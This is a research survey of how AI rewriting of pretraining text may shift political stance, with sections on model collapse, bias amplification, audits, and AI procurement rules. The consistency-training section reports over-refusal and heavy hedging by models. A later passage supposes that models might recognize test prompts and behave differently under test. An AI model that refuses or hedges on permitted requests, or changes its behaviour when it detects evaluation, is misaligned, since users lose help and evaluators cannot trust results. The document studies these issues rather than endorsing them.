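The first formula also assumes that the developer picks pages at random. If a classifier instead picks mostly pages by opponents of the freeze, with an average stance of 0.20, then μ becomes 0.20 and the shift is two thirds larger.

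### Does every pass have the same pull?

The five-pass result depends on the rewriter pulling just as hard each time. Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, tested something similar by having six models pass texts along chains of 50 rewrites. For each property of the text, they fitted a line

final value = I + s × initial value,

which has a fixed point at I ÷ (1 − s). This is the same algebra as the linear rule, with s as the share of the initial value that survives the whole chain.

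The pull differed greatly between properties. Toxicity quickly dropped to nearly zero, whereas positivity kept much of its original spread when the models were told only to rephrase. The pull was stronger when the models were told to continue a text or take inspiration from it than when they were told to rephrase it. Perez and colleagues didn't measure stance, but if political text behaves similarly, "parasites" would disappear from the Elm Court leaflet within one or two passes, while the leaflet's stance might change more slowly.

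Not every property has a single neutral point. With the two Llama 3 models, positivity scores gathered around two separate values. *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026) found that repeated paraphrasing or translation can fall into a cycle or keep producing new sentences.

Repeated rewriting may also stop changing the text. Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?*, had GPT-5.5 revise 50 research abstracts ten times each. With randomness turned off, the first revision changed about 6 percent of the text and the tenth changed 0.03 percent. On average, the model first returned an abstract unchanged after 2.6 passes.

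The linear rule also predicts that each change will be smaller than the last, but with all texts approaching the same stance. The abstracts settled while still describing different research. If stance settles in the same way, five passes by one model would shift it little more than two would, and the 0.60 in the table would be too high. This is less reassuring for a pipeline that changes its model or prompt between passes, because the new rewriter may make many changes to text that the old one had stopped changing.

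### How a network amplifies a small bias

The original purpose of the linear rule was to study what happens when people read each other's edited posts. Tsirtsis and colleagues started from a standard model of opinion change, which Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen published in 1990, and added an AI editor:

xᵢ(t + 1) = λᵢxᵢ(0) + (1 − λᵢ) Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ f(xⱼ(t))

Here xᵢ(t) is person i's opinion at time t. The weight Wᵢⱼ is person j's influence on person i, and each person's incoming weights add up to 1. The stubbornness λᵢ measures how strongly person i holds to their starting opinion. At each step, people combine their starting opinion with the weighted average of their contacts' opinions as they appear after the AI has edited them.

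The AI editor has the same effect as an extra contact, shared by everyone, whose opinion is fixed at v. As people move toward v, they write posts closer to v. The AI moves those posts closer still, which moves their readers further toward v.

If everyone is equally stubborn and each person has the same total influence on others, the long-run shift in average opinion is the AI's one-off bias, (1 − m)(v − μ), multiplied by

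(1 − λ) ÷ [λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m)].

The multiplier is greater than 1 whenever m(1 − λ) > λ. With m = 0.8, it is about 1.6 when λ = 0.3 and 3.2 when λ = 0.1. In the second case, a one-off bias of 0.06 would eventually move average opinion by 0.19. If λ is 0.5 or more, the network can't amplify the bias.

A weaker edit has a larger multiplier because it interferes less with people's opinions as they pass through the network. The total shift is still smaller because there is less bias to multiply.

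The researchers then simulated a network of about 80,000 Twitter users with 1.7 million follower connections. They used gemma-3-12b-it's actual edits to estimate how it shifts posts, rather than assuming a linear rule. In the simulations about abortion, 60 percent of users had the AI edit everything they posted. The long-run shift in average opinion was up to 8.9 times the one-off bias.

The ratio of 8.9 is the largest across a range of settings, not a typical one, and a large multiple of a small bias can still be small. The model uses a real network but artificial values for users' opinions and stubbornness, and nobody has checked the prediction against people on a platform.

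### When a corpus behaves like a network

The multiplier doesn't apply to a corpus that a developer rewrites once, because rewriting one document doesn't change the others. If a rewriter softens the tenants' leaflet, the owners' notice stays the same, so the shift is only the one-off bias.

Amplification requires rewritten text to return as input for more rewriting. This could happen if a developer reuses an old rewritten corpus as raw material, or if people and models publish text based on the rewrites and the next web crawl collects it. It could also happen if readers change their minds and write new pages. This last case would be close to the original social-network model.

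Suppose each new corpus consists of a share q of untouched originals, with the rest made up of rewrites of the previous corpus. Its average stance then follows

μ(t + 1) = qμ(0) + (1 − q)[mμ(t) + (1 − m)v].

This is the same equation as for average opinion in the network, with q in place of λ. The share of originals does the job of people's stubbornness. For the rent-freeze corpus, the long-run results are:

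| Share of originals in every round | Long-run average stance | Shift compared with one full pass |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.45 | 0.8 times |
| 10% | 0.59 | 3.2 times |
| None | 0.70 | 5 times |

With this rewriter, amplification begins when the share of originals falls below about 44 percent. The half-and-half mixtures common in current pipelines would be just above that threshold, provided the "originals" have not been rewritten.

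That condition is getting harder to meet. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) analyzed more than 5 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. After correcting for AI detector errors, it estimates that 24 percent of pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. The share had risen by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, up from 4.6 points a year over the previous two years.

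The increase is greatest on sites that few others link to, such as those of small businesses and local organizations. In the least-linked group, 27.5 percent of pages contained AI text, compared with 11.6 percent in the most-linked group. A tenants' union's website would probably be in the least-linked group, so a model developer looking for local advocacy written without AI may find less of it each year.

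These figures don't measure slant, and many models wrote the text. If developers and web users choose rewriters at random, and all the rewriters have the same m, together they pull the text toward the average of their neutral points. Their pulls would cancel out only if their neutral points lay on opposite sides of the existing average, and the editing experiment gives little reason to expect that.

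### Training on the output of earlier models

So far, only the text has changed. In recursive training, the model that writes it also changes, because each generation learns from text that an earlier one produced. The best-known result is model collapse, in which generative models get worse as developers train successive ones on more and more AI-generated data. Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, describe how common patterns become more common, rare ones fade and the output looks increasingly like a template. *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (2024) defines total collapse as the extreme case, in which a model ends up producing a single token.

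Part of this is bad luck in sampling. Riis (2026), in *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems*, considers a word that makes up a fraction r of a corpus. The chance that it is missing from a new batch of M generated words is

(1 − r)ᴹ.

A word with a frequency of one in a million has a 37 percent chance of being absent from a batch of a million words. If the word is absent and the batch replaces the whole corpus, a model that learns only from the batch cannot restore it.

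Riis calls this process drift and distinguishes it from selection, in which people or filters choose what to publish. Drift doesn't favor either side of a debate, because a rare phrase is as likely to gain a little as to lose a little, so its expected share stays the same. But rarer phrases are more likely to vanish, and calls for a rent strike are probably rarer than calls to pay on time. Selection can change the expected share directly, for instance if a quality filter keeps calm text more often. The proofs concern simple models that predict each word from the few before it, so they are more useful for understanding the mechanism than for predicting its speed in a large language model.

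*Bias Amplification* tested recursive training on political news. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-2 on 1,518 articles, with equal numbers from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets. They then trained ten more generations, each on articles that the previous one had written. A classifier labeled 53.7 percent of the first model's articles as right-leaning, and the share peaked at 67.6 percent in the sixth generation.

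By the tenth generation the articles were largely incoherent, so their political labels don't mean much. The direction of the drift also depends on the model and the data, since it was toward the left in the earlier experiment with political tweets. Still, the rise began while the text was more readable, so a slant can apparently grow before the text becomes incoherent.

In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) report similar evidence for gender bias. They repeatedly trained a small Qwen model on professional biographies it had written itself, each continuing from the opening words of a real one. After one round, a measure of how unequally the model recognized men's and women's occupations rose from 13.2 to 15.8, while its score on a general knowledge test hardly changed. By the fifth round, the bias measure had reached 19.4, but the knowledge score had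 also dropped by a quarter. When the model instead wrote whole biographies from a few examples, the bias rose at first and then fell almost to its starting level.

### What self-training does to style

Recursive training doesn't make every feature of language rarer. Liu (2026), in *Self-Training Doesn't Flatten Language*, repeatedly trained five small models on their own text and tracked 17 features over 11 generations, counting the original model as the first. The features ranged from surface markers, such as "however", to constructions that require more elaborate grammar. In GPT-2, these were some of the changes:

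| Feature | Change by the last generation |
|---|---|
| Connectives such as "however" and "moreover" | +126% |
| Hedges such as "perhaps" | +44% |
| Dashes | +29% |
| Subjunctives | −53% |
| Passive constructions | −56% |
| Question marks | −92% |
| Exclamation marks | −99% |

Common measures of complexity rose at the same time. Words became longer, vocabulary within each passage became more varied and sentence diagrams became deeper. A developer who checked only those measures could conclude that the text had improved.

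Liu argues that features requiring more layers of grammar disappear faster, and that this depth predicts their decline better than rarity does. Across all five models, the correlation between depth and decline was 0.54. GPT-2 showed no such pattern when Liu trained it on fresh human text instead, which is good evidence that self-training was the cause.

The claim that deep syntax "dies" is too strong for the larger models. In the largest, with 2.8 billion parameters, surface markers more than quadrupled on average, while features involving clause structure fell by only 3 percent. In another of the larger models, question marks became more common. Also, all the prompts were plain statements, which discouraged questions and exclamations from the start.

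If the pattern holds for larger models, it would change political writing unevenly. Leaflets and speeches use questions and exclamations to involve the audience, while reports use hedges and connectives. Self-training would make the corpus sound more like reports, even if its stance did not change.

### Why keeping real data helps

Many collapse experiments discard the old data in each round. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared this with adding each round's output to all earlier data. In every round, they trained new models of up to 125 million parameters from scratch on short children's stories. The models' errors grew round after round when generated stories replaced the old ones, but stayed level or fell when the stories accumulated.

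They also proved a version of this result for simple linear models. If each batch replaces the last, every round adds a similar amount of random error, and the total grows without limit. If the batches accumulate, the i-th batch is only one part in i of the data, and the error it adds shrinks in proportion to 1/i². The sum

1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …

never exceeds 1.65, however many rounds there are. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) adds that the final model can still be worse than one trained only on real data.

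This protection is weaker against slant. Random errors partly cancel out, but a rewriter shifts the text in the same direction every time. Suppose the developer of the rent-freeze corpus never deletes anything. In each round, the rewriter processes a representative sample of everything collected so far, and the developer adds a batch the size of the original corpus. By the linear rule, the average stance rises from 0.40 to 0.48 after five rounds, compared with 0.60 if each batch replaced the last. It reaches 0.57 after 100 rounds and keeps rising toward the neutral point of 0.70, so accumulation slows the slant but doesn't stop it before that point. If the developer always rewrote the original pages, and never earlier rewrites, the average could never pass 0.46.

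The news experiment gives mixed support. Including a random tenth of the real articles in every round kept the text coherent and reduced the right-leaning share to 41.9 percent in the last generation. Wang and colleagues then repeated the experiment with only centrist articles. Including real articles again prevented collapse, but the centrist share of the output rose from 72.9 to 88.2 percent. They conclude that the method failed to stop bias amplification. However, all the real articles in that version were centrist, so the model may have become better at imitating them.

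### Errors that many models share

A single round of rewriting can also have a wide effect if many developers use the same rewritten corpus. Riis proves that an idealized learner recovers the word probabilities of its training text, and shows that a simple word-counting model and a small neural network both approach those probabilities. If a public corpus has lost most of its rent-strike leaflets, every model trained mainly on it will tend to underestimate how often tenants make such demands.

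This makes it harder for one model to check another. Suppose n models make errors of the same average size, and the errors of any two have a correlation of r. Averaging the models' answers reduces the variance of the error to

r + (1 − r) ÷ n

times that of a single model. If the errors are unrelated, ten models cut the variance by 90 percent. If r = 0.78, ten models cut it by only 20 percent, and no number of models could cut it by more than 22 percent.

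*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations that high, from 0.74 to 0.82, between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no forecasting questions. But the study measured errors against actual outcomes, and some outcomes surprise every sensible forecaster. Three good models trained on completely different texts would also miss those outcomes, so the correlations overstate how much bias the models share.

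Wrong answers to multiple-choice questions provide better evidence, because there are several ways to be wrong. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models often choose the same wrong answer, especially if they are accurate or share characteristics. A Google model and one from the company Writer, which have no publicly known connection, gave the same answer to 99.9 percent of the questions that both got wrong. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions in a large test that all 37 of its models got wrong. On one of them, every model picked the same wrong answer out of nine, although a mistake in the answer key would have the same effect.

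Neither study shows that shared pretraining text caused these errors. The models may also have had similar post-training, and some questions have one especially plausible wrong answer. To isolate the cause, researchers would have to train several kinds of model on the same rewritten corpus and on different ones, then compare how often the models make the same mistakes.

Shared errors matter most when the checking model can't see the original page. A model given both versions of the Elm Court leaflet could detect that the rent strike is missing from the shorter one, even if its own training text rarely mentioned rent strikes. A model given only the shorter version would have to infer that tenants with mouldy bedrooms had probably demanded something, and it would have little basis for that inference if its training text contained no such demands.

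## Tests of safeguards against slanted rewriting

Developers could try to keep slant out of rewritten text by changing the rewriter's instructions, filtering or diluting its output, or training it to treat both sides alike. No published test seems to have measured whether any of these safeguards reduces political slant in a pretraining corpus. The available tests concern other tasks, and the most thorough evaluates a training method for chat assistants.

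### Instructions and fidelity filters

The easiest safeguard is to tell the rewriter to preserve each text's meaning. In the tweet experiment from *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, models given this instruction still shifted the tweets' stances. The instruction therefore isn't enough on its own, though the experiment didn't test whether it helps.

A fidelity filter discards rewrites that lost too much of the original. Researchers have used fidelity checks to measure accuracy, not slant, and even a strict filter could pass a rewritten tenants' leaflet that had lost only its demands. Counting demands separately from facts would fix this. The filter would still miss any preference of the rewriter's that the new model picks up from faithful paraphrases, though that is unlikely to matter if the new model didn't start as a copy of the rewriter.

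### Originals and extra rewriters

Mixing original pages in with the rewrites dilutes a slant, as in the rent-freeze calculation, but published tests of half-and-half mixtures measured benchmark scores, not stance. Mixing also can't restore the tenants' own words if the pipeline's filter removed the originals that contained them. And if the developer rewrote a page because it looked harmful, adding the original back returns the text the developer meant to keep out.

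Dividing the pages among several rewriters helps only if their slants point in different directions, and in the tweet experiment they mostly didn't. A developer could instead give every page to several rewriters and set aside the pages they disagree on. This would catch one model's misreading of a joke, but not a misreading they all share. Nobody seems to have tested either arrangement for slant.

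### Tagging a page and keeping its words

Tagging marks a page as harmful without changing the author's words. Maini and colleagues inserted a marker meaning "potentially unsafe content" at random positions in pages their classifiers had flagged. The markers amounted to 5 percent of a page's length, or about 50 in a page of 1,000 tokens. They never appeared in pages the classifiers rated safe, so the model could learn to associate them with harmful text.

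A method called Safe Beam Search uses this association when the model writes. At each step, it considers several possible continuations and checks how likely the model is to produce the marker after each one. It discards the half most likely to be followed by the marker and continues with the most probable of the rest.

After further training on harmless math problems, models that had seen the markers in pretraining complied with about 8 percent of harmful requests, compared with about 30 percent for models that had seen them only in later fine-tuning. Markers worked better at 5 percent of the text than at 3 or 10 percent. However, the models with markers in pretraining had also trained on rewrites, refusals and moral lessons, so the experiment doesn't show that markers could replace rewriting. It also didn't measure political effects.

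A tag depends on someone's judgment of what is manipulative. If the classifiers flag the Elm Court leaflet but not the owners' misleading notice, the model learns that tenants' arguments are unsafe, and Safe Beam Search steers it away from writing similar ones. Unlike a rewrite, a mistaken tag can be undone, because a later developer can delete the markers and recover the leaflet. A tag giving only a page's source and type, such as "leaflet, tenants' union", would require less judgment, but its effect is untested.

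### Training a model to treat both sides alike

*Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, by Phan, Kim and colleagues, defines covert political bias as a difference in how a model treats comparable topics from opposite sides. A harsh answer about one party isn't biased in this sense if the model is equally harsh about the other.

Their taxonomy lists 38 techniques in seven categories. The table gives one technique from each, with an invented example from Elm Court.

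| Category | Technique | How a rewriter might use it |
|---|---|---|
| Information selection | Cherry-picking | Gives the nine-year average rent increase and omits the recent 30 percent |
| Framing and emphasis | Burying information | Mentions the mould halfway through a long paragraph on repairs |
| Linguistic manipulation | Verbs that cast doubt | Tenants "claim", owners "report" |
| Agency and causality | Hiding who acted | "Rents went up" for "the owners raised the rent" |
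| Sourcing and authority | Unequal labels | Calls the owners' adviser an expert and the tenants' adviser an activist |
| Rhetorical deflection | Whataboutism | Answers the complaint about mould by noting that some tenants pay late |
| Epistemic double standards | Asymmetric skepticism | Asks for evidence of the mould but not of the repairs |

To measure the bias, the researchers paired 50 left-coded topics with right-coded ones, such as labor unions with the Chamber of Commerce. They asked models to describe or argue how good, bad, right or wrong each topic is, using five prompt templates, for a total of 1,000 pairs of questions. A judge model then gave two kinds of score:

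- **Sentiment consistency** is high if the two answers in a pair use similar rhetoric and framing.
- **Helpfulness consistency** is high if the model answers each question directly and in substance.

A model needs to be both balanced and helpful. It can look balanced by hedging every answer, but then it is useless. It can also be helpful by going along with every question, yet still use different rhetorical tricks for each side.

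The training used reinforcement learning, in which a model writes answers, a judge scores them, and the training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Phan and colleagues applied it to Qwen3-14B as follows:

1. They took about 1,000 topics from Wikipedia's list of controversial issues and had a model select those with a clear left-right divide in American or Western politics. About 500 remained.
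2. For the helpfulness half of the training, they wrote 500 requests such as "Tell me how bad X is", covering positions on both sides. A judge rewarded direct answers and penalized refusals and heavy hedging.
3. For the sentiment half, they used 500 neutral requests to "tell me about" a topic. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote two reference answers to each, called anchors, one with a covert left-wing slant and one with a covert right-wing slant.
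4. A judge placed each of Qwen's answers on a scale from 1 (like the left anchor) to 5 (like the right anchor), and rated its helpfulness from 0 to 2.

For the neutral requests, the reward is

reward = balance points × helpfulness points.

An answer gets 4 balance points if it is in the middle of the scale, 2 if it is one step to either side, and 1 if it is at either end. It also gets 3 helpfulness points if it is helpful, 1 if it avoids the question, and 0 if it is broken. The final score is the product of the two, so a helpful, balanced answer scores 12. A helpful but slightly slanted answer scores 6, which is more than the 4 for a balanced answer that avoids the question.

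### Results and side effects

GPT-5.5 judged the main results, and training used a different judge. The even-handedness scores come from a separate public test of whether a model helps both sides with comparable requests.

| Measure | Qwen3-14B before | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment consistency | 20.9% | 61.5% |
| Helpfulness consistency | 51.6% | 95.1% |
| Even-handedness | 82% | 98% |
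| Refusals in the even-handedness test | 4% | 0% |
| Answers in that test that add opposing views | 39% | 43% |

A small model trained on about 1,000 prompts outperformed much larger ones, although its sentiment score of 61.5 percent still leaves a lot of unequal treatment. Grok 4.1 Fast, the best of the other models in the main comparison, scored 47.4 percent for sentiment and 87.6 percent for helpfulness.

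Prompting alone did worse. When the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.7 the even-handedness instructions that Anthropic uses on its website, sentiment consistency rose from 39.3 to 50.8 percent, but helpfulness fell from 64.3 to 52.4, so the average of the two hardly changed. A rewriter told to be neutral might likewise become more balanced by leaving out more of every side's arguments.

The training also had effects beyond tone. In a test of policy preferences, Qwen moved from −8.1 to −5.0 on an axis where a simulated Joe Biden scores −9.4 and a simulated Mitt Romney +9.5. In another test, the researchers inferred how the model values the lives of people with different political views, compared with moderates. The typical ratio fell from about 28:1 to about 5:1. These changes may be welcome, but the first means the method changed the model's apparent opinions as well as its even-handedness.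 The main experiments don't cover abilities such as math or programming, so any harm to these abilities is unknown.

The scores depended on the judge. With DeepSeek V4 Pro as judge, the trained model scored only 45.2 percent for sentiment consistency. The trained model came first under all four judges, but the order of the other models changed. GPT-5.5 ranked narrowly first among the commercial models in that comparison when it was the judge and fourth when Gemini was.

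The two anchors define what counts as balanced, so a model trained with lopsided anchors would inherit the error, as Phan and colleagues acknowledge. They tested whether the left and right anchors were clearly distinguishable, and found 97.6 percent of Gemini's pairs usable but only 44.6 percent of GPT-5.5's, mostly because GPT-5.5's two versions were too alike. This test would not catch lopsided anchors, because a mild left-wing answer and an extreme right-wing one are also easy to distinguish, and the midpoint between them would lean right. The midpoint may be wrong even with good anchors, because it can give a fringe view the same weight as a consensus. The taxonomy counts this false balance as a form of manipulation.

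The evaluation pairs are also open to dispute. They match Karl Marx with Adam Smith, and empathy with logic. A reader who thinks one half of a pair deserves more criticism would see equal treatment as biased.

Nobody has published a test of this method on a model that rewrites documents. A developer could adapt it by giving the rewriter matched leaflets from both sides and rewarding similar treatment. The reward would also need a fidelity score in place of the helpfulness score, because a rewriter that deleted the demands from every leaflet would still treat both sides the same.

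### How to run a matched-pair audit

A developer doesn't have to retrain a rewriter to find out whether it is slanted. An audit can use pairs of texts with the same technique and opposite politics. The Elm Court leaflet, for example, could go with this one from an invented landlords' association:

> The parasites on the council have put our property tax up 30 percent in two years while rain comes through roofs we can't afford to mend. Don't pay the June installment. Come to the town hall on Tuesday and make the council vote down the rent freeze.

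The audit would go as follows:

1. **Write the pairs.** Cover many topics and techniques, including calm ones such as selective statistics. Match the length, the hostility, the accuracy and the number of demands.
2. **Have people check them.** The checkers should have varied politics and should look for differences that could justify unequal treatment. One might object that refusing to pay tax is an offense in many places, while withholding rent is usually a civil matter. The auditor could then replace both lines with a call to boycott a meeting.
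3. **Run both texts through the pipeline.** Use the same classifier, prompt and settings, and generate several rewrites of each text, because the output varies.
4. **Compare the flag rates.** Subtract the share of right-wing texts that the classifier flags from the share of left-wing texts.
5. **Compare the stance shifts.** Measure how far each rewrite moves away from its original's side, average this for each side and subtract. With equal numbers of texts for and against each policy, the gap is twice the size of the average bias β in the tweet experiment.
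6. **Compare the claims retained.** List each original's facts, reasons and demands, and count how many survive. Readers who don't know the purpose of the audit should do at least some of the counting.

Suppose an auditor tests 1,000 texts a side, and the classifier flags 42 percent of the left-wing texts and 30 percent of the right-wing ones. The gap is 12 points. If the two samples are independent, the 95 percent margin of error is

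1.96 × √(0.42 × 0.58 ÷ 1,000 + 0.30 × 0.70 ÷ 1,000) ≈ 0.042,

or about 4 points. The true gap is therefore probably between 8 and 16 points. With only 100 texts a side, the margin would be 13 points and the same gap could be chance.

The two texts in a matched pair aren't independent, and using the pairing usually makes the estimate more precise. Suppose the classifier flags both texts in 270 pairs, only the left-wing text in 150 and only the right-wing text in 30. The flag rates are still 42 and 30 percent, but the margin of error on the difference falls to about 2.5 points, because the 820 pairs that got equal treatment no longer add noise. A thousand pairs made by inserting different names into ten templates would be much less informative than this calculation assumes.

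A gap in flag rates matters even if the rewriter treats all flagged texts alike. If rewriting removes half the demands from flagged texts, left-wing texts in this example lose 21 percent of their demands and right-wing texts lose 15 percent.

### Auditing SafeWeb

Outsiders could run such an audit on much of the SafeWeb pipeline, since the prompts are public and the language models that scored and rewrote the pages can be downloaded. Maini and colleagues also released a classifier, but its name refers to a larger version of the embedding model than the one the paper describes, so its flag rates might not exactly match the original pipeline's.

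A researcher could check how rewriting changed real pages by finding political pages in FineWeb-Edu, locating their released rewrites in SafeWeb, and comparing the stance and claims in each pair. If the data don't link rewrites to their sources, the researcher would have to match them by content. Matching by content could miss the most heavily rewritten pages, which matter most for the audit.

Real pages also don't come in pairs that differ only in their politics. If left-wing pages lost more claims, that could be because they contained more insults or calls to action. Comparing pages with similar harm scores wouldn't solve this, because the scores could be slanted too. Invented pairs are better for isolating the effect of politics, but real pages are useful for measuring how much text it affects.

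### Unreliable judges and artificial prompts

An audit of thousands of texts would probably need a model to score stance, and a model's scores can depend on wording as well as meaning. In *Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance*, four models rated their agreement with up to 239 policy statements on a seven-point scale. Rewording the statements without changing their meaning, for example by replacing "request" with "make a request for", typically moved the two Gemma models' ratings by 0.5 to 1.2 points. Random variation between repeated answers was 0.2 to 0.4 points.

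The experiment measured how much the models themselves agreed with a statement, not how well they judge where another text stands. A model might be steadier as a judge. But half a point on the agreement scale equals 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is more than the shift from one full rewriting pass in the rent-freeze example.

Random errors in the judge's scores would mostly average out over 1,000 texts, but a consistent error, such as scoring all polished text as more favorable to one side, would not. Auditors could test for consistent errors by having people carefully paraphrase the same texts. If the paraphrases scored differently from the originals, the difference would probably come from the judge.

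The wording of test prompts can also distort results. *Templated or fully synthetic?* (Chalkidis, 2026) compared prompts made by inserting topics into fixed templates with prompts that Claude Opus 4.8 wrote to imitate real users. The same model showed different political leanings on the two kinds of prompt. The difference was clearest for prompts meant to be neutral, where the templates exaggerated the model's leaning in the direction of the inserted text.

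Three people ranked the prompts by how likely a real person would be to type them. They ranked the Claude-written prompts about as high as real ones and the templated prompts lower. Models distinguished the templated prompts more sharply than people did, so a model might be able to recognize a test and behave differently, although Chalkidis did not check this.

In the consistency training paper, Grok 4.3's sentiment consistency ranged from 7 to 47 percent across the five templates. An audit of a rewriter should therefore use texts that resemble real leaflets and articles, even though tightly controlled pairs are easier to compare.

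### What developers must disclose

Article 53 of the European Union's AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the content used for training. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets a common minimum for these summaries. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, developers that use online data must list the websites that supplied the most data.

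The duty has applied to new models since August 2, 2025, and providers of older models have until August 2, 2027, to comply, according to Spain's open-data portal, datos.gob.es (2025). A list of websites can help outsiders find the original pages, but it doesn't show how a rewriter changed them.

Providers must also keep technical documentation on how they trained and tested a model. Tsirtsis and colleagues argue in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* that it is unclear whether this obliges them to test for political nudging or to report it. Providers of the largest models must also assess systemic risks, but the researchers doubt that a slant in edited text would qualify. The Act's rules on systems intended to influence elections wouldn't apply, because editing tools aren't intended to influence votes. The same reasoning would probably exempt models that rewrite training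 data.

The United States has set conditions for selling models to the federal government. In July 2025 President Trump signed an order titled "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", and *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) turned it into instructions for agencies. The order requires models to be truthful when users ask for facts, and to be neutral and nonpartisan. Developers may not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" into a model's outputs unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

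The memo requires agencies to request an acceptable use policy, resources for users, a way to report violations, and a summary document about the model, system or data. It also lets them ask about pretraining steps that affect factual accuracy and about the results of bias tests, including tests with pairs of political prompts. An agency could ask about rewriting, but the memo does not specifically require vendors to disclose it. A slant that a rewriter introduces by accident might not count as intentional. The memo lapses in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

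The wording of actual contracts varies. Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* that a Pentagon memo of October 20, 2026, treats both principles as mandatory and supplies model contract language. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the government, chose milder terms for its clause, which took effect on October 19. Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that the agency dropped the ban on embedding partisan judgments and most mentions of "unbiased AI principles".

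A GSA contract clause now requires contractors to use "reasonable efforts to design, train, and configure" a model to answer factual questions accurately and objectively. The government may run its own tests for bias and "unsolicited ideological content", and contractors have seven days to report a change that materially increases bias. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, from the law firm Wiley, says formal rulemaking will follow, so the wording could change again.

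### Who should set the standard?

The case for the federal approach is that a buyer may decide what to buy, and that public agencies shouldn't use partisan tools. But the government is a party to many political disputes. Trump's order gives diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) as its example of an ideological dogma, and another administration could choose a different one. Developers that wanted federal contracts would then have a reason to change how they rewrite text after an election.

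Companies have raised more practical objections. Will (2026), in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, reports that Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and others criticized parts of the June draft, and lists the "unbiased AI principles" among the disputed provisions. CGP (2026), a contractors' association, argued that most of its members only use or integrate other companies' models and cannot generally guarantee their neutrality. This is a strong argument against holding a reseller responsible for a pretraining corpus, but a much weaker one for excusing the developer that chose the rewriter and wrote its prompt.

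Phan and colleagues suggest that developers could look to a citizens' assembly, a group of randomly selected people who deliberate and recommend policy. They point out that the midpoint between left and right on an issue isn't always where most people would agree. An assembly would be more independent of the government and the companies, but its consensus could still be unfair to a small group with an unpopular demand, such as tenants on a rent strike. They also mention having language models simulate the assembly, which would be cheaper but could bring back the models' own biases.

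Regulators would not need to agree on a standard of neutrality to require developers to publish their rewriting prompts and audit results. People who disagreed about what counts as fair could then examine the same data on how often texts were flagged and which demands the rewrites dropped, and submit their own pairs of texts for testing.
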